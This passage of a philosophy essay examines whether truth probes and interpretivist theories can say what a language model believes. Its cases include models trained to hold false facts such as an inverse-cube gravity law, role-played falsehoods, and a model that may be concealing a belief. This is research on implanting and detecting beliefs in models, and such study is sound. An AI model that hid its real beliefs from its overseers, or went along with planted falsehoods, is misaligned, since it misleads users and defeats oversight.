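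A change in a language model's circumstances is hard to distinguish from a change in the model itself, because developers often continue training a model after they build it. If a little more training on unrelated material made the conversion disappear, it would be natural to say that the model had been concealing its belief in 350°F. Interpretivists who count such training as a circumstance can agree, and they will find fewer cases in which a probe is right but total behavior contradicts it, because many inner states would affect behavior after some likely change. Those who don't count it have to accept that a model can acquire a belief about baking from training that had nothing to do with baking. Both views are consistent, but counting the training as a circumstance seems closer to what safety researchers need, since they care about what a model will do after its next update.

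### Gravity by two laws

Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe in an inverse cube law of gravity, under which doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull to an eighth instead of the actual quarter. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it, the model correctly identified the law as false. No single answer to "What does it believe about gravity?" fits both behaviors.

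People can be like this. A woman who has moved house writes her new address on every form, but for weeks she drives toward the old house after work. Philosophers who hold that belief is fragmented would say she has two bodies of information that guide her in different settings. She believes she lives at the new address when she fills in a form, but the old address guides her when she drives. This explains her behavior better than a single contradictory set of beliefs, because nobody could use such a set to predict which way she would turn.

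On this proposal, the model believes the cube law while solving problems and rejects it while criticizing texts. On the rival proposal, it rejects the law throughout but goes along with its training in exercises. An interpretivist can choose between them by observing the model in other settings. For example, one could have it check a satellite's planned orbit, once as homework and once as a real engineering job in which it may question the figures. If it corrects the law only when it is free to object, the second proposal looks better. If it uses the law in both cases and objects only when somebody asks for a critique, the first looks better.

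Sometimes there may be no good answer to the question of what the model believes. Suppose researchers give the model 100 problems and 100 critiques. If it uses the cube law in all the problems and rejects it in all the critiques, one short rule predicts all 200 responses, and by Dennett's test the divided pattern is real. If it picks a law at random in each problem, no description of its answers to the problems is shorter than a list of them. Dennett would then have no reason to think that the model has a belief about gravity that it uses in problems.

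Friedman and Duede find it hard to see how researchers could discover fragmented beliefs with classifier probes. But a researcher can run the probe in each context. If it reads "true" for the cube law during problems and "false" during critiques, the readings match the two fragments. If it reads "false" in both, this is some evidence that the model uses the law in problems without believing it, and the researcher should then look for settings in which it stops using the law. Getting the same reading in both contexts doesn't by itself show that the model holds a single belief, since the probed state may influence the critiques but not the problems.

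The four positions treat a steady reading differently:

- A follower of Davidson would use it as a hint. Charity favors interpretations that keep contradictions to a minimum, and the reading suggests one that might do so.
- Dennett would accept whichever account predicts better, and would accept that two accounts might do equally well.
- Lewis's scheme assigns beliefs to a system's total state at each moment, so it can ascribe different beliefs to the model in different conversations. If the same partial state is present in both and normally works as disbelief in the cube law, the scheme can treat the problems as the exception.
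- A representationalist would ask whether the network stores one claim about gravity or two, and would expect probes and interventions to settle it.

Role-play produces the same kind of split in unmodified models. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the models playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. A model playing a conspiracy theorist asserts that the government faked the Moon landing, but as the assistant it says the landing was real. The researchers define the model's "default belief" as what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and they keep only questions that the assistant answered correctly in five samples.

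They then inserted both the true answer and the character's answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes failed. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on elementary facts and on examples in which the correct answer goes against an instruction. It separated true answers from the characters' falsehoods better than the earlier probes, and passed the three tests that had revealed their failures.

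The new probe's steadiness doesn't show that the assistant's beliefs are the model's real ones. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the assistant as their standard for safety reasons, because users are exposed to a falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. An interpretivist would want to know how far the character's views extend. If a model playing a flat-earther is asked for the quickest flight from Santiago to Sydney and recommends the direct route across the southern Pacific, the best interpretation is that it believes the Earth is round and is playing a part. If a long conversation makes it plan everything around a flat Earth, even after the user stops the role-play, the part has become one or more fragments of the model's beliefs.

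A model may also change its answer when a user challenges it. Sutradhar and Roger asked their trained models about an implanted fact, then asked whether they were sure, then told them that authoritative sources disagreed. Their models kept to the fact less often than models trained on a single fact, even though the lens had found no sign that they took it to be false. These results need not conflict. Someone who believes that a shop closes at six will usually drop the belief when the owner denies it, and nobody concludes that they never held it. Reasonable believers give way to good evidence, so the test is a better measure of how firmly a model holds a belief than of whether it has the belief.

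A probe's reading can also change while behavior stays the same. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes an experiment in which training a model with 8 billion weights on one false claim about mathematics lowered a truth probe's reading for unrelated true statements from 0.90 to 0.70. The reading for false statements hardly changed, from 0.02 to 0.03. One of the true statements was that the Great Wall of China is in China. If the model answers questions about the wall exactly as before, an interpretivist has no reason to think that it has become less sure where the wall is. A representationalist needn't think so either, since the training may have moved the states that the probe reads without changing what those states do. Researchers therefore need to recheck the probe before concluding from a changed reading that a belief has changed.

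### Four verdicts on independence

A readout can be independent evidence of belief by adding new information, by being shown reliable without relying on interpretation, or by taking precedence over the best interpretation of the AI's total behavior when the two conflict. The four positions differ most on whether a readout can take precedence in this way.

| Position | New information | Separate credentials | Power to overrule |
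|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Yes: a correlation that has held so far supports guesses about conduct nobody has seen | No: only interpretation shows which inner states go with which beliefs | No: the demand that the whole make sense decides what the subject believes |
| Dennett | Yes: facts about the insides help predict what the system will do | No: an inner state gets its content from its function in the whole system | No: once the pattern of behavior is complete, a readout has nothing further to be right about |
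| Lewis | Yes: inner states are among the physical facts that the interpreter may use | No: the best scheme for the kind settles which state is which belief | Sometimes: a state keeps its usual content when it misfires in an exceptional case |
| Representationalism | Yes: the readout reports on the state that is the belief | Possibly: a theory of representation might fix the content, but tests of use must show that it is believed | Yes: behavior is only evidence, if the state does the work of a belief inside |
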